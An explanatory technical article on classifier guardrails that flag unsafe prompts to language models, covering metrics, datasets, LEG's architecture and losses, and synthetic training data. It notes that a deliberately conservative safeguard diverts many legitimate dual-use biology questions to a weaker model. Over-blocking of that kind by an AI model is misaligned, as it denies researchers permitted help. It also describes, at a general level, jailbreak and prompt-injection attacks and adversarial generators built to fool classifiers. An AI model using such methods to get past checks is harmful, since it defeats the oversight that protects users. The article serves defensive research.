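# Classifier guardrails for unsafe prompts, and what explainability adds to them

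## What is a prompt guardrail, and how is its accuracy measured?

A prompt guardrail is a separate model or filter that checks a user's request before a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, answers it. The guardrail labels each prompt safe or unsafe. Safe prompts go to the language model unchanged. If a prompt is unsafe, the surrounding software may refuse it, send it to a weaker model, or queue it for human review. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition, in which guardrails are dedicated classifiers that evaluate prompts and responses against a safety policy, before or after the language model writes its answer. A classifier is any model that sorts its input into a fixed set of classes.

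Developers usually train the language model itself to refuse harmful requests, but there are two reasons to add a guardrail as a second check. The first is that a guardrail is cheaper and more flexible, as Islam and Surdeanu (2026) argue in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*. Developers have to retrain a language model to change what it refuses, but they can change a guardrail without touching the model. Law, culture and company policy also differ in what they allow, so one model may need different filters in different places. The second reason is that refusal training can fail against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round it. In *WildGuard* (2024), Rao, Han and colleagues found that adding their own guardrail to the chat interface cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 79.8% to 2.4%.

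Anthropic runs classifiers on every user request to its models Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the biology classifiers are smaller, automated AI systems, and when one flags a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 5, a capable model with less ability in biology. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, call the safeguards "deliberately conservative". Because of this caution, a large fraction of dual-use questions in fields such as virology and drug design goes to the fallback model, and Anthropic does not recommend the two Fable models for professional biology research. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists safety classifiers as one of several layers of protection for its flagship GPT-6 Astra, alongside refusals learned in training and offline abuse detection.

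### Encoders, decoders and guards that reason first

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An encoder reads the whole prompt at once and represents each token using the text before and after it. A small final layer then turns the result into a label. A decoder works from left to right and generates one token at a time, so a decoder guardrail gives its verdict by writing a word such as "unsafe". Zaratiana and colleagues object that this treats classification as text generation. They argue that the delay grows with the length of the output, and that the guardrail uses billions of parameters (numbers learned in training) to choose between a few labels. They are promoting their own encoder, but the point about delay follows from the decoder's design.

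Lightweight classifiers have roughly 20 million to 500 million parameters and output a label instead of text. LEG (Islam and Surdeanu) is an encoder that comes in three sizes, with 22, 86 and 304 million parameters. It labels the prompt and marks the words in it that explain the label. GLiGuard has about 300 million parameters. The operator lists the checks to run and their possible labels in the input, and the model scores all of them in a single pass.

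Guards built on full language models are tens of times larger. Meta started this line of work in 2023 with Llama Guard, a language model tuned to sort prompts and responses according to a list of risks. Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters, followed. Such models have broad knowledge from their general training, which may help with risks that the safety data doesn't cover. But they aren't always flexible. ShieldGemma handles one policy at a time, so checking for several risk categories takes several runs, as Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues point out in *AEGIS2.0* (2025).

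Some newer guards reason about a prompt before classifying it. GuardReasoner, which comes in sizes from 1 to 8 billion parameters, generates a reasoning trace and then a verdict. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in 20 and 120 billion parameter sizes, also produces an account of its reasoning. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI unveils new gpt-oss-safeguard models for adaptive content safety*, it applies safety policies that the developer writes and can revise at the time of use.

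### Harmful content and manipulation

People often use the word "unsafe" both for requests for harmful content, such as bomb-making instructions, and for attempts to manipulate the model. A jailbreak wraps a request in role-play, an invented rule or some other device that gets past the refusal training. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model is processing for someone, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. Harmful content and manipulation don't always occur together. An injected instruction to forward a file may contain no offensive words, and a direct question about bombs involves no manipulation.

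A model can be better at catching toxic prompts than jailbreaks, or the reverse. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained an encoder on six older toxicity datasets combined and ran it on real chatbot prompts. It caught 37% of the toxic prompts but only 5% of the jailbreaks. When trained only on ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of hate speech, the same encoder flagged 80% of the jailbreaks and 61% of the toxic prompts, though about four in five of its alarms were false. The test half of the data contains only about 90 jailbreaks, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the direction of the first result is clear.

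A prompt can also use jailbreak tactics while making a harmless request. Rao and colleagues included such prompts, for which the correct verdict is "safe". Zaratiana and colleagues therefore classify harm and jailbreak strategy separately, using 14 categories of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies. They can label a prompt unsafe because it uses a detected strategy, but for their published results they combined only the general safety label and the harm categories, because that rule gave the best average score.

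Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 detects jailbreaks and injections. It does badly on the content datasets that Islam and Surdeanu used, probably in part because those datasets are the wrong test for it.

### Three datasets, three meanings of "unsafe"

Islam and Surdeanu tested LEG on three public datasets that appear repeatedly in work on its competitors. One of them, ToxicChat0124, is the 2024 version of a dataset by Lin and colleagues.

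| | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 34,248 samples | about 92,000 items, 86,759 of them for training | 10,166 prompts |
| Source of the prompts | existing collections, including deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers | mostly synthetic, with some real chats and human-written prompts | real users of a public chatbot demo, March and April 2023 |
| Who labelled them | 12 annotators, at least three per item | largely machines for the training set, three people per item for the test set | four researchers, after an automatic pre-filter |
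| Share unsafe | about 52% of the human-labelled samples | about 44% of the test prompts | 7.1% in the first release, under 7% in the 2024 version |

ToxicChat is the only one of the three meant to preserve the mix of real traffic. To save labour, Lin and colleagues used Perspective API, Google's toxicity scorer, to mark 4,668 of their first 7,599 prompts as non-toxic without labelling them by hand. In a trial, the filter missed one toxic prompt out of 48.

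Datasets define "unsafe" differently. ToxicChat takes its definition from research on offensive language and adds an extra label for jailbreaking. WildGuardMix covers 13 categories of risk, including misinformation, copyright violations and private information, so a polite request can be unsafe there without being toxic. AEGIS2.0 has 12 core categories, including profanity, and nine finer ones.

In AEGIS2.0, annotators judged whole exchanges, and Ghosh and colleagues gave each prompt the verdict of its exchange. A prompt therefore counts as unsafe if it drew a harmful answer from Mistral-7B, the older language model that supplied most of the responses, even if the prompt's wording would pass as safe. Jailbreak attempts count as unsafe for the same reason. A guardrail that receives only the prompt has no access to the model's answer. Annotators could also label doubtful cases "needs caution",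 and 3,840 exchanges received that label. Ghosh and colleagues treated them as safe in their experiments; treating them as unsafe would raise the unsafe share from 52% to 65%.

People disagree about these labels too. The annotators of AEGIS2.0 agreed about 74% of the time. For harmful prompts in the WildGuardMix test set, Rao and colleagues report a Fleiss kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. ToxicChat reports 96% agreement in a trial with 720 prompts, but two people who each marked 7% of the prompts at random would agree on about 87% of them. Majority votes remove some of this noise, but a one-point difference between two guardrails is still weak evidence that one of them is better.

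### Precision, recall and the share of unsafe prompts

Suppose that 10,000 prompts reach a guardrail and 100 of them are unsafe. Recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the guardrail catches. At a recall of 90%, it catches 90 and misses 10. The false-positive rate is the share of safe prompts that it labels unsafe. At a rate of 5%, the 9,900 safe prompts produce 495 false alarms. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Here it is only about 15% (90 out of 585), even though the guardrail looks good on the first two measures.

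Unsafe F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), on a scale of 0 to 100. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, and in the example it is about 26. Plain accuracy would hide the problem, because the guardrail gives the right verdict on about 95% of all prompts. A guardrail that called every prompt safe would catch no unsafe prompts and still reach 99% accuracy.

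The low precision comes from the mix of prompts. If u is the share of unsafe prompts and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = uR / (uR + (1 − u)F).

With recall at 90% and the false-positive rate at 5% throughout, 10,000 prompts give the following:

| Share unsafe | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | Unsafe F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% | 3 |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 26 |
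| 7% (about as in ToxicChat) | 630 | 465 | 58% | 70 |
| 44% (as in the WildGuardMix test set) | 3,960 | 280 | 93% | 92 |
| 52% (as in AEGIS2.0) | 4,680 | 240 | 95% | 92 |

The guardrail is the same in every row, so a fall in F1 from 92 on AEGIS2.0 to 70 on ToxicChat could come from the mix of safe and unsafe prompts alone, though in practice the prompts also differ in difficulty. The mix also changes the score that a trivial filter would get. Labeling every prompt unsafe earns an F1 of 68 on a set with the AEGIS2.0 mix and 13 on a set with 7% unsafe prompts, so a score of 70 is barely better than that on the first set but far better on the second.

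The example is realistic. In Islam and Surdeanu's error analysis, the 86-million-parameter version of LEG, trained and tested on ToxicChat0124, had a recall of 89.5% and a precision of 54.09%. Just under 7% of the prompts were unsafe, so its false-positive rate works out to between 5% and 6%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would fall to about 14% on traffic with 1% unsafe prompts. A classifier of this kind outputs a probability, and the operator can choose the threshold above which a prompt counts as unsafe. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but lets more unsafe prompts through.

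Recall and the false-positive rate on a benchmark are better guides than F1 to how a guardrail will perform in a product, because F1 also depends on the share of prompts that are unsafe. The operator has to supply that share for the product's own traffic. ToxicChat's 7% comes from prompts that anonymous visitors sent to a public demo in spring 2023, and the share may be far lower for an assistant inside a company.

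### In-domain and out-of-domain tests

An in-domain test uses held-out prompts from the same dataset as the training data. An out-of-domain test uses a different dataset, which is closer to conditions after release, when users write prompts that the developers did not collect. Lin and colleagues' encoder reached an F1 of 72.1 on ToxicChat after training on the other half of ToxicChat, but 42.7 after training on six older toxicity datasets combined. Much of the older data came from social media, where people post opinions, whereas chatbot users ask questions and give instructions.

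Islam and Surdeanu trained LEG on each of their three datasets in turn and tested it on all three, which gives three in-domain and six out-of-domain results for every model size. An out-of-domain score reflects both unfamiliar prompts and a different definition of "unsafe". A model that had learned the AEGIS2.0 rules perfectly would still be marked wrong on ToxicChat prompts where the two datasets' definitions disagree.

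The out-of-domain test sets are also not fully separate from the training data. Islam and Surdeanu compared the vocabulary of each test prompt with that of every training prompt, and most out-of-domain test prompts had little in common with the training data. However, about 10% of the AEGIS2.0 test prompts are nearly identical to a prompt in the WildGuardMix training set, with a word overlap of at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, probably because both datasets draw on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations from Anthropic. Comparisons with GuardReasoner are a bigger problem because its training mixture included data from AEGIS, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat. Its scores on these test sets should therefore be compared with the in-domain scores of other guardrails.

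## How does a small classifier judge a prompt and mark the words behind its verdict?

Islam and Surdeanu illustrate LEG with prompts such as "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data". The right verdict is "unsafe", and the training labels mark four of the twelve words as the reason: "hack", "steal", "personal" and "data". LEG produces the verdict and the word labels in a single pass. Its encoder turns the text into vectors (lists of numbers), and a few very small layers on top turn the vectors into labels.

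### The encoder

The encoder is DeBERTa-v3, which Microsoft researchers pretrained on general text. It splits a prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 128,000. Common words usually have their own token, so the example prompt has about twelve tokens. A rare or misspelled word is split into several. The encoder then looks up a vector for each token in a table, so "hack" starts with the same vector in every prompt.

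Each layer of the encoder then updates every token's vector by mixing in the other tokens' vectors, weighted by what the tokens are and how far apart they are. By the last layer, the vector for "hack" also carries information about the account and the stealing. In a request for a hack for peeling garlic, the same word would have a different vector, so the layers on top can give it a different label.

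DeBERTa-v3 comes in four sizes, and LEG uses three of them:

| | LEG xs | LEG base | LEG large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder layers | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Numbers in each token's vector | 384 | 768 | 1,024 |
| Parameters in the encoder layers | 22 million | 86 million | 304 million |
| Parameters in the lookup table | 49 million | 98 million | 131 million |
| Parameters that LEG adds on top | 1,925 | 3,845 | 5,125 |

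The last two rows follow from the vocabulary size and the vector lengths, and they correct the usual figures for LEG's size. *DeBERTaV3* (He, Gao and Chen, 2021) gives 22 and 86 million as "backbone" parameters, which leaves out the lookup table. With the lookup table included, the smallest LEG stores about 71 million parameters and the largest about 435 million. The lookup table takes up memory but adds almost no computing time, because the encoder fetches only one row per token. Leaving it out makes no real difference when comparing LEG with a guardrail of 8 billion parameters, but it could matter when comparing LEG with another small classifier.

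The way Microsoft pretrained the encoder also suits the job. A second network replaced some of the tokens in a text with plausible alternatives, and DeBERTa-v3 learned to tell whether each token was original or a replacement. LEG's word-marking task has the same form, since it also gives each token one of two labels based on context. This may partly explain why so little needs to be added on top of the encoder, but Islam and Surdeanu used no other encoder, so we can't tell from their results how much the choice contributed.

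### One vector for the verdict

Prompts differ in length, and the verdict needs a single vector of fixed size. In their own tests on sentences, He and colleagues used the vector of a marker that stands at the start of every text. LEG uses attention pooling instead, which is a weighted average of all the token vectors with weights that the model learns to set. If h_i is the vector of token i, the weight of the token is

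α_i = exp(w·h_i + b) / Σ_j exp(w·h_j + b)

and the vector for the whole prompt is

v = Σ_i α_i h_i.

Here w is a learned vector as long as h_i, and b is a learned number. The product w·h_i is a score for how much the token should count. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. (The constant b has no effect on the result, since it multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same factor.)

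Suppose that "hack" and "steal" each score 2 in the example prompt and the ten other words score 0. Applying the model's arithmetic to these invented scores gives "hack" and "steal" a weight of about 30% each and each of the other words about 4%. The vector v then consists mostly of the two verbs, with a little of every other word.

The prompt classifier is a linear layer. It takes the dot product of v with each of two learned vectors and adds a constant to each result, which gives one score for "safe" and one for "unsafe". A softmax, which also produced the pooling weights, turns the two scores into probabilities. If the unsafe score is 3 points higher than the safe score, the probability of "unsafe" is 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95%.

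### A label for every word

A separate linear layer labels the words. It works like the prompt classifier, but takes each token's vector h_i instead of the pooled vector v, and gives each token a probability of being unsafe. According to clulab's model card for *LEG-1.0-aegis2.0-large*, one of the released versions, the model returns a 1 or 0 for the prompt and a list of its words, each with a 1 or 0. The standard output contains no probabilities, so an operator who wants a stricter or looser threshold has to call the model differently and work from the raw scores.

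LEG produces the verdict and the word labels in parallel. Neither classifier receives the other's output, so LEG can classify a prompt as unsafe without marking any words, or mark words in a prompt it classifies as safe. A design that computed the verdict from the marked words alone would prevent these mismatches. In LEG, the only links between the two classifiers are a shared encoder and training labels that usually agree with each other. This design does not guarantee that the marked words show what the verdict was based on, so that has to be tested by experiment.

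The verdict does have word-by-word parts of its own. The pooling weights add up to 1 and the prompt classifier is linear, so its scores are a weighted average of the scores it would give to each token alone:

W v + c = Σ_i α_i (W h_i + c),

where W and c are the classifier's learned numbers. Each term of the sum is exactly what one token's vector contributes to the verdict. LEG doesn't output these terms. Its marks come from the other layer, which learned from reference labels which words a good explanation would cite. The terms would not be a perfect explanation either, because by the last layer each vector has already absorbed information from its neighbours, and some of what "account" contributes really comes from "hack".

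### Cross-entropy and focal loss

Islam and Surdeanu train the encoder and the added layers together. At each step, they run a batch of 16 labelled prompts through the model and compute a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. They then adjust every parameter slightly to lower the loss. The verdict labels come from the datasets, and the word labels come from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model. Some prompts have no word labels, so their word loss is zero and the encoder learns only from their verdict labels.

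Both classifiers start from cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. If the model assigns probability p to the correct label, the cross-entropy is −log p (natural logarithm), or about 0.05 at p = 0.95 and 1.2 at p = 0.3.

LEG adds to this a version of focal loss, which comes from computer vision. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to train a detector that checks about 100,000 positions in every image, nearly all of them empty background. Each easy background position had a small loss, but their total far exceeded the loss from the few positions with an object. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class and γ is an exponent that the developer picks. An exponent of 2 worked best in the paper's experiments. With that exponent, the loss at p = 0.9 is 100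 times lower than plain cross-entropy, while the loss for a misclassified example, with p at or below 0.5, is at most 4 times lower.

LEG keeps the whole cross-entropy and puts the focal loss on top, scaled by a number δ between 0 and 1:

loss = [1 + δ(1 − p)^γ] × (−log p).

The value of δ depends on the token or prompt. The extra term can at most double the loss, and it fades as the model becomes confident of the right label. With δ = 0.8 and γ = 2, the figures are as follows. (The exponent is an assumption, since Islam and Surdeanu list their other training settings but no value for γ.)

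| Probability of the correct label | Cross-entropy | Focal loss on its own | LEG's multiplier | LEG's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 2.70 | 1.72 | 5.16 |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.59 | 1.39 | 1.68 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 1.20 | 0.83 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.001 | 1.008 | 0.106 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.0001 | 1.002 | 0.051 |

LEG's loss is much closer to plain cross-entropy than to the original focal loss. Under cross-entropy, a mistake at p = 0.3 counts 11 times as much as an easy success at p = 0.9. Under LEG's loss it counts 16 times as much, and under focal loss alone about 560 times. So LEG's loss gives hard cases only modestly more weight than cross-entropy does, and it does little to keep a large majority of easy cases from dominating training. LEG's word labels have such a majority, because most words in most prompts are harmless. This may be why removing the extra terms changed most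 of LEG's scores only slightly and improved some of them.

The word loss for a prompt is the average over its tokens, which hides errors in a similar way. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.3 for "data" in the example prompt and 0.95 for each of the other eleven words, the average cross-entropy is only about 0.15, although the model has missed one of the four words it should have marked.

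### Extra weight from a word's usual use

The number δ is what Islam and Surdeanu call a polarization score. It measures how lopsidedly a token occurs in safe or unsafe contexts across the training data. For a token that occurs c_safe times in safe contexts and c_unsafe times in unsafe ones,

δ = |c_safe − c_unsafe| / (c_safe + c_unsafe + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A token with 90 unsafe and 10 safe occurrences scores 80/100, or 0.8, the value behind the table above. A token that is equally common in both scores 0. If the token's label in the prompt at hand goes against its more common use, δ is zero whatever the counts are.

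Their example is the word "kill". In "How to kill someone?" its label is unsafe, which agrees with its usual use, so δ applies. In "How to kill a computer process?" its label is safe, so the loss is just the cross-entropy. With the 90 and 10 occurrences from before, if the model gives the correct label for "kill" a probability of 0.3 in both questions, the loss for the word is 1.68 in the question about a person and 1.20 in the question about a process.

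δ only strengthens the push towards the given label, so it is a little misleading for Islam and Surdeanu to say that the zero keeps noisy global statistics from affecting the learning. Without the zero rule, a harmless "kill" would get extra weight too, and training would put more emphasis on the cases where context reverses the usual meaning. The rule makes more sense as a precaution against bad labels. A language model wrote the word labels, and one that contradicts the rest of the data is more likely to be a mistake. The drawback is that genuine exceptions count for less than typical uses. Islam and Surdeanu reply, correctly, that the encoder still sees each word in context and still learns from the correct label. The counts scale the loss during training and are not used when LEG checks a live prompt.

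Another problem with raw counts is that they depend on the dataset's mix of safe and unsafe prompts as well as on the word. Islam and Surdeanu don't define "context" precisely. If it means the whole prompt, a neutral word such as "the" has roughly 93 safe occurrences for every 7 unsafe ones in ToxicChat, where about 7% of prompts are unsafe, so it scores 0.86 as a strongly "safe" word. A word must be more than 13 times as common in unsafe prompts as in safe ones to lean towards unsafe at all. In AEGIS2.0, where about half the prompts are unsafe, "the" scores close to zero. If "context" means the token's own label, scores lean even further towards safe, because most words in even an unsafe prompt are labelled safe. Dividing each count by the total for its class would fix this. The harm is probably small in practice, because a neutral word is easy to label and the focal factor then removes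 nearly all of the extra weight.

The verdict has its own score, which pools the counts of all tokens whose label matches the label of the prompt. It adds up the differences |c_safe − c_unsafe| and divides them by the total number of occurrences. Again the score is zero if the pooled counts lean the wrong way. For the hacking prompt, suppose that the training data contain these (invented) counts:

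| Word | Unsafe contexts | Safe contexts |
|---|---|---|
| hack | 90 | 10 |
| steal | 80 | 20 |
| personal | 150 | 250 |
| data | 300 | 700 |

With "hack" and "steal" alone, the score would be (80 + 60)/200, or 0.7. But the labels also mark "personal" and "data", and the pooled counts for all four words are 620 unsafe and 980 safe, which lowers the score to about 0.39. The prompt then gets no extra weight, because the counts for one common word outweigh those for "hack" and "steal". A longer explanation that includes common words can therefore remove the extra weight from an obviously unsafe prompt.

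### Balancing the two tasks

Each training step now yields two losses, L₁ for the verdict and L₂ for the words, and the program needs one number to minimise. LEG combines them as

total = L₁/(2σ₁²) + L₂/(2σ₂²) + log σ₁ + log σ₂,

where σ₁ and σ₂ are two extra parameters that the model learns along with the rest. The method comes from Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, who wanted one network to identify the objects in a street scene and estimate their distance. Fixed weights worked badly for them. The right balance depended on whether they measured distance in metres or millimetres, and finding it by trial and error could take days per trial.

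They treated each task's errors as random noise with variance σ². If the errors follow a bell curve, the loss for a squared error L is L/(2σ²) + log σ, plus a constant, so errors in a noisy task count for less. Without the log σ term, training could shrink the total loss to almost nothing by making σ enormous, without the network learning anything.

The best value of σ for a given loss takes two lines of calculus. The derivative of L/(2σ²) + log σ with respect to σ is

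−L/σ³ + 1/σ,

and this is zero when σ² = L. So the best variance for a task equals its current loss, and the task's weight, 1/(2σ²), becomes 1/(2L). If the verdict loss is 0.2 and the word loss is 0.05, the verdict gets a weight of 2.5 and the words a weight of 10. Each task then contributes 0.5 to the total, which is the sense in which neither dominates.

Both of LEG's tasks are classification, for which Kendall and colleagues used 1/σ² in place of 1/(2σ²). Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues (2024) show in *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning* that the best variance is then 2L, so the weight is still 1/(2L).

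Putting the best values back into the formula gives a total of 1 + ½ log L₁ + ½ log L₂. Equal proportional improvements therefore count equally, so halving the word loss from 0.05 to 0.025 is worth as much as halving the verdict loss from 0.2 to 0.1. That is a sensible default if both outputs matter equally, but in a guardrail the verdict arguably matters more, since it decides whether a prompt gets through. The formula doesn't account for this, and in the example it gives the verdict a quarter of the weight of the word labels. A task's loss may also be large because the task is harder, not because its labels are noisy. Lowering its weight is then the opposite of what the focal term does within each task, where hard examples get relatively more weight.

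All this describes the best σ, but training may reach a σ far from it, because σ moves in small steps like any other parameter. Kirchdorfer and colleagues trained the same network twice on indoor photographs, with different starting weights each time, and the weights took about 100 passes through the data, a quarter of the training run, to behave alike. They recommend computing the weights directly from the current losses instead.

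LEG trains for only three passes at a learning rate of 0.00002. Its training algorithm, AdamW, usually moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each step, and three passes through WildGuardMix take at most about 16,000 steps. Suppose that σ starts at 1, the program stores it as log σ² (as Kendall and colleagues advise), and it has the same learning rate as the other parameters. Then log σ² can move by about 0.33 in total, which is enough to raise a weight from 0.5 to about 0.7. To reach the weights of 2.5 and 10, it would have to move by 1.6 and 3.0. On ToxicChat, which has about 5,000 training prompts, it could move by only 0.02. Both weights would also rise together as long as both losses were below 1, so their ratio would stay close to 1 and LEG would in effect add its two losses.

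That might do no harm, but it would mean that the learned weighting contributes little to LEG's results. LEG's two losses are both built on cross-entropy and start on a similar scale, unlike distances and object labels, which have different units. The choice of weights also seems to matter less in larger networks. In one of the street-scene tests by Kirchdorfer and colleagues, a network with equal weights did 60% worse on average than separate networks for each task, while one with learned weights did 9% worse. With a larger pretrained network, the gaps shrank to 5% and 0.5%. Islam and Surdeanu report neither the starting nor the final values of σ, and a separate, higher learning rate for σ would change the calculation. Printing the two values at the end of a training run would answer the question.

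## Where does the training data come from, and how good are synthetic labels?

LEG trains on safety labels from public datasets and word labels from GPT-4o-mini. Language models also played a large part in creating those public datasets. Guardrail developers use language models to write prompts, label whole prompts as safe or unsafe, and label the words that justify a verdict. Some guardrails that reason before they classify also train on reasoning traces from a language model. Synthetic data is cheap, and it fills gaps in other sources. Ordinary traffic contains few unsafe prompts, and none of LEG's three datasets originally marked the words that make a prompt unsafe.

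### How GPT-4 wrote most of WildGuardMix

About 87% of the training items in WildGuardMix have a synthetic prompt. Rao and colleagues started with plain requests for harmful content. They listed narrow topics by hand, such as body shaming, under their 13 risk categories. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a topic and a description of its category, and asked for three specific and realistic requests that a language model should refuse. A program then removed near-duplicates.

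The dataset also needs safe prompts that look unsafe. Without them, a classifier could do well in training by reacting to words such as "kill" whatever the context. GPT-4 wrote these prompts too, following ten categories from XSTest, a test suite for exaggerated caution. One category is figurative language, such as "firing away" with questions in a debate. Another is requests for fictional characters' private information, such as Captain Ahab's social security number.

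For jailbreaks, Rao and colleagues borrowed tactics from real users. They used OpenAI's Moderation API, a harm classifier, to find suspicious messages in two large collections of chats, and GPT-4 to separate each user's goal from their tactics. Then they rewrote their synthetic prompts with two to seven randomly chosen tactics each. They did this for both harmful and harmless prompts so that a classifier can't treat the tactics themselves as proof of harm.

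People wrote the remaining prompts. Older safety datasets supplied 9,491 items (11%) and real chats 1,888 (2%).

### What the synthetic prompts contributed

To measure what each part adds, Rao and colleagues removed one part at a time and retrained their 7-billion-parameter guardrail. The F1 scores for harmful prompts were as follows:

| Training data | Average of five public benchmarks | WildGuardMix test set | Jailbreak-style prompts in that test set |
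|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86.1 | 88.9 | 85.5 |
| Without synthetic jailbreak-style prompts | 84.6 | 84.4 | 77.1 |
| Without synthetic plain prompts | 83.6 | 89.8 | 85.7 |
| Without real chats | 83.9 | 88.7 | 84.6 |
| Without older human-written prompts | 84.8 | 86.8 | 84.5 |

The synthetic jailbreak-style prompts make up nearly half of the training items. Removing them lowered performance by 8.4 points on the jailbreak-style test prompts but only 1.5 points on the public benchmarks. The jailbreak-style test prompts come from the same pipeline as the synthetic training prompts, so some of the 8.4-point drop may come from the classifier no longer being trained on that pipeline's style.

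The real chats are only 2% of the items, but training without them lowered the ToxicChat score by 10.3 points, which accounts for nearly all of the 2.2-point drop in the five-benchmark average. The real chats evidently contain something that the roughly 75,000 synthetic items lack, most likely the way people actually write to a chatbot. Rao and colleagues concede that their synthetic prompts may not match natural ones.

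LEG's results are consistent with this. In Islam and Surdeanu's tests, the largest LEG scored 61.7 on ToxicChat after training on WildGuardMix and 70.0 after training on AEGIS2.0, which is less than half the size of WildGuardMix. Style may not fully explain the difference, since AEGIS2.0 includes profanity as a risk and so may be closer to ToxicChat's definition of "unsafe".

Training on harmless prompts with alarming words does seem to reduce false positives. On the safe prompts in XSTest, the largest LEG had a false-positive rate of 1.6% after training on WildGuardMix and 22% after training on AEGIS2.0. But GPT-4 wrote those harmless prompts in WildGuardMix to fit XSTest's categories, so testing on XSTest makes any guardrail trained on WildGuardMix look better than it is. AEGIS, the predecessor of AEGIS2.0, has a similar problem. Rao and colleagues trained their guardrail on data that included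 the prompts behind the AEGIS training set, so its F1 of 89.4 on the AEGIS test set is close to an in-domain result.

### Labels for whole prompts

A prompt written by GPT-4 is first labelled according to the request, so a request for a harmful prompt yields one labelled "unsafe". GPT-4 doesn't always write what was requested, so Rao and colleagues also had it label the items, and re-sorted those whose label didn't match the intended one. They then had people label a sample of 500 items. On prompt harm, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the annotators 92% of the time. If the majority is taken as correct, about one label in twelve is wrong, although the annotators often disagreed with each other as well.

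The labels for the real chats came from the Moderation API, which is a weak source. In Rao and colleagues' own tests, its F1 score was 25.4 on ToxicChat and 9.6 on HarmBench. HarmBench contains only unsafe prompts, so the API can't raise false alarms there, and an F1 of 9.6 means that it caught about 5% of the prompts. Some of the 944 real chats labelled "benign" are therefore probably harmful, though perhaps not many, since most real prompts are harmless. The 944 harmful chats include only harm that the API can recognise, so polite or disguised harm is likely to be rare among them.

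A guardrail that learns from these labels can inherit the systematic errors of OpenAI's models, and the test set may not reveal them. After the annotators had labelled the test set, Rao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on it and inspected the items where GPT-4 and the annotators disagreed. Any correction from this check moves a label towards GPT-4's answer. If GPT-4 and the annotators made the same mistake, the check can't find it. The effect is probably small, but it favours guardrails that GPT-4 helped to train.

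### Generators that look for the classifier's mistakes

WildGuardMix's pipeline produces the same kinds of prompt regardless of what the classifier has already learned. An alternative is to train a generator to write prompts that the current classifier gets wrong. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) built the DuoGuard guardrail this way in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, mainly to make up for the shortage of safety data in languages other than English.

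They started with about two million labelled texts from public sources, 81% of them in English. The classifier is a language model with 0.5 billion parameters whose last layer they replaced with one that outputs labels. The generator has 8 billion parameters and is an "uncensored" model, meaning that it seldom refuses to write harmful text. Each round has four steps:

1. The generator takes a prompt from the public data and writes eight new ones in a chosen language, on the same topic and with the same intended label.
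2. The generator's original version rates the harmfulness of each new prompt from 1 to 5. A prompt survives only if the rating fits its intended label (at most 2 for safe, at least 3 for unsafe). Refusals drop out, as do prompts much longer or shorter than the original.
3. The classifier judges the surviving prompts. The ones it gets wrong join the training data, and the classifier trains again from scratch.
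4. The generator trains on pairs of its own prompts and learns to prefer the one that the classifier got wrong.

A round takes about 74 hours of computing on hardware comparable to Nvidia's H100.

In the idealised version of this loop, the generator's reward for a prompt is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the intended label. A penalty with weight β keeps the generator close to its original version. The best generator then writes each prompt with a probability proportional to

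q × p^(−1/β),

where q is the probability that the original generator would have written it. With β = 1, a prompt at p = 0.1 gains a factor of nine over one at p = 0.9.

Deng and colleagues prove that the generator and classifier converge to an equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing alone. But the proof requires β to be above 8, and they trained the generator with 0.01, so the theorem doesn't cover DuoGuard as they built it. Even at an equilibrium, the classifier could give wrong verdicts, because it would be fitting the generator's intended labels whether or not they are right.

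Deng and colleagues show the benefit of the synthetic data only in a chart. They describe substantial gains over the public data alone in French, Spanish and German after one round, and similar scores across those languages and English after two. They describe no such gain for English. DuoGuard's average F1 in English is 74.9, against 63.4 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, but the 1.7 million English texts from public sources may explain much of that lead. Those texts include the training sets of ToxicChat and BeaverTails, two of the six benchmarks. DuoGuard is well ahead on both, but behind on XSTest and OpenAI's moderation benchmark.

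### When a million extra prompts help less than cleaning

Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple published more detailed figures in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025). They trained a classifier with 300 million parameters and measured what each step added. They first used language models to generate a million prompts, half of them safe. About 200,000 were paraphrases of existing prompts that changed the tense or replaced as many words as possible with synonyms, and the rest were new.

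They separately tried cleaning the original data. They trained the classifier until most examples had a low loss, then removed the group whose loss stayed high because they suspected many of those examples were errors.

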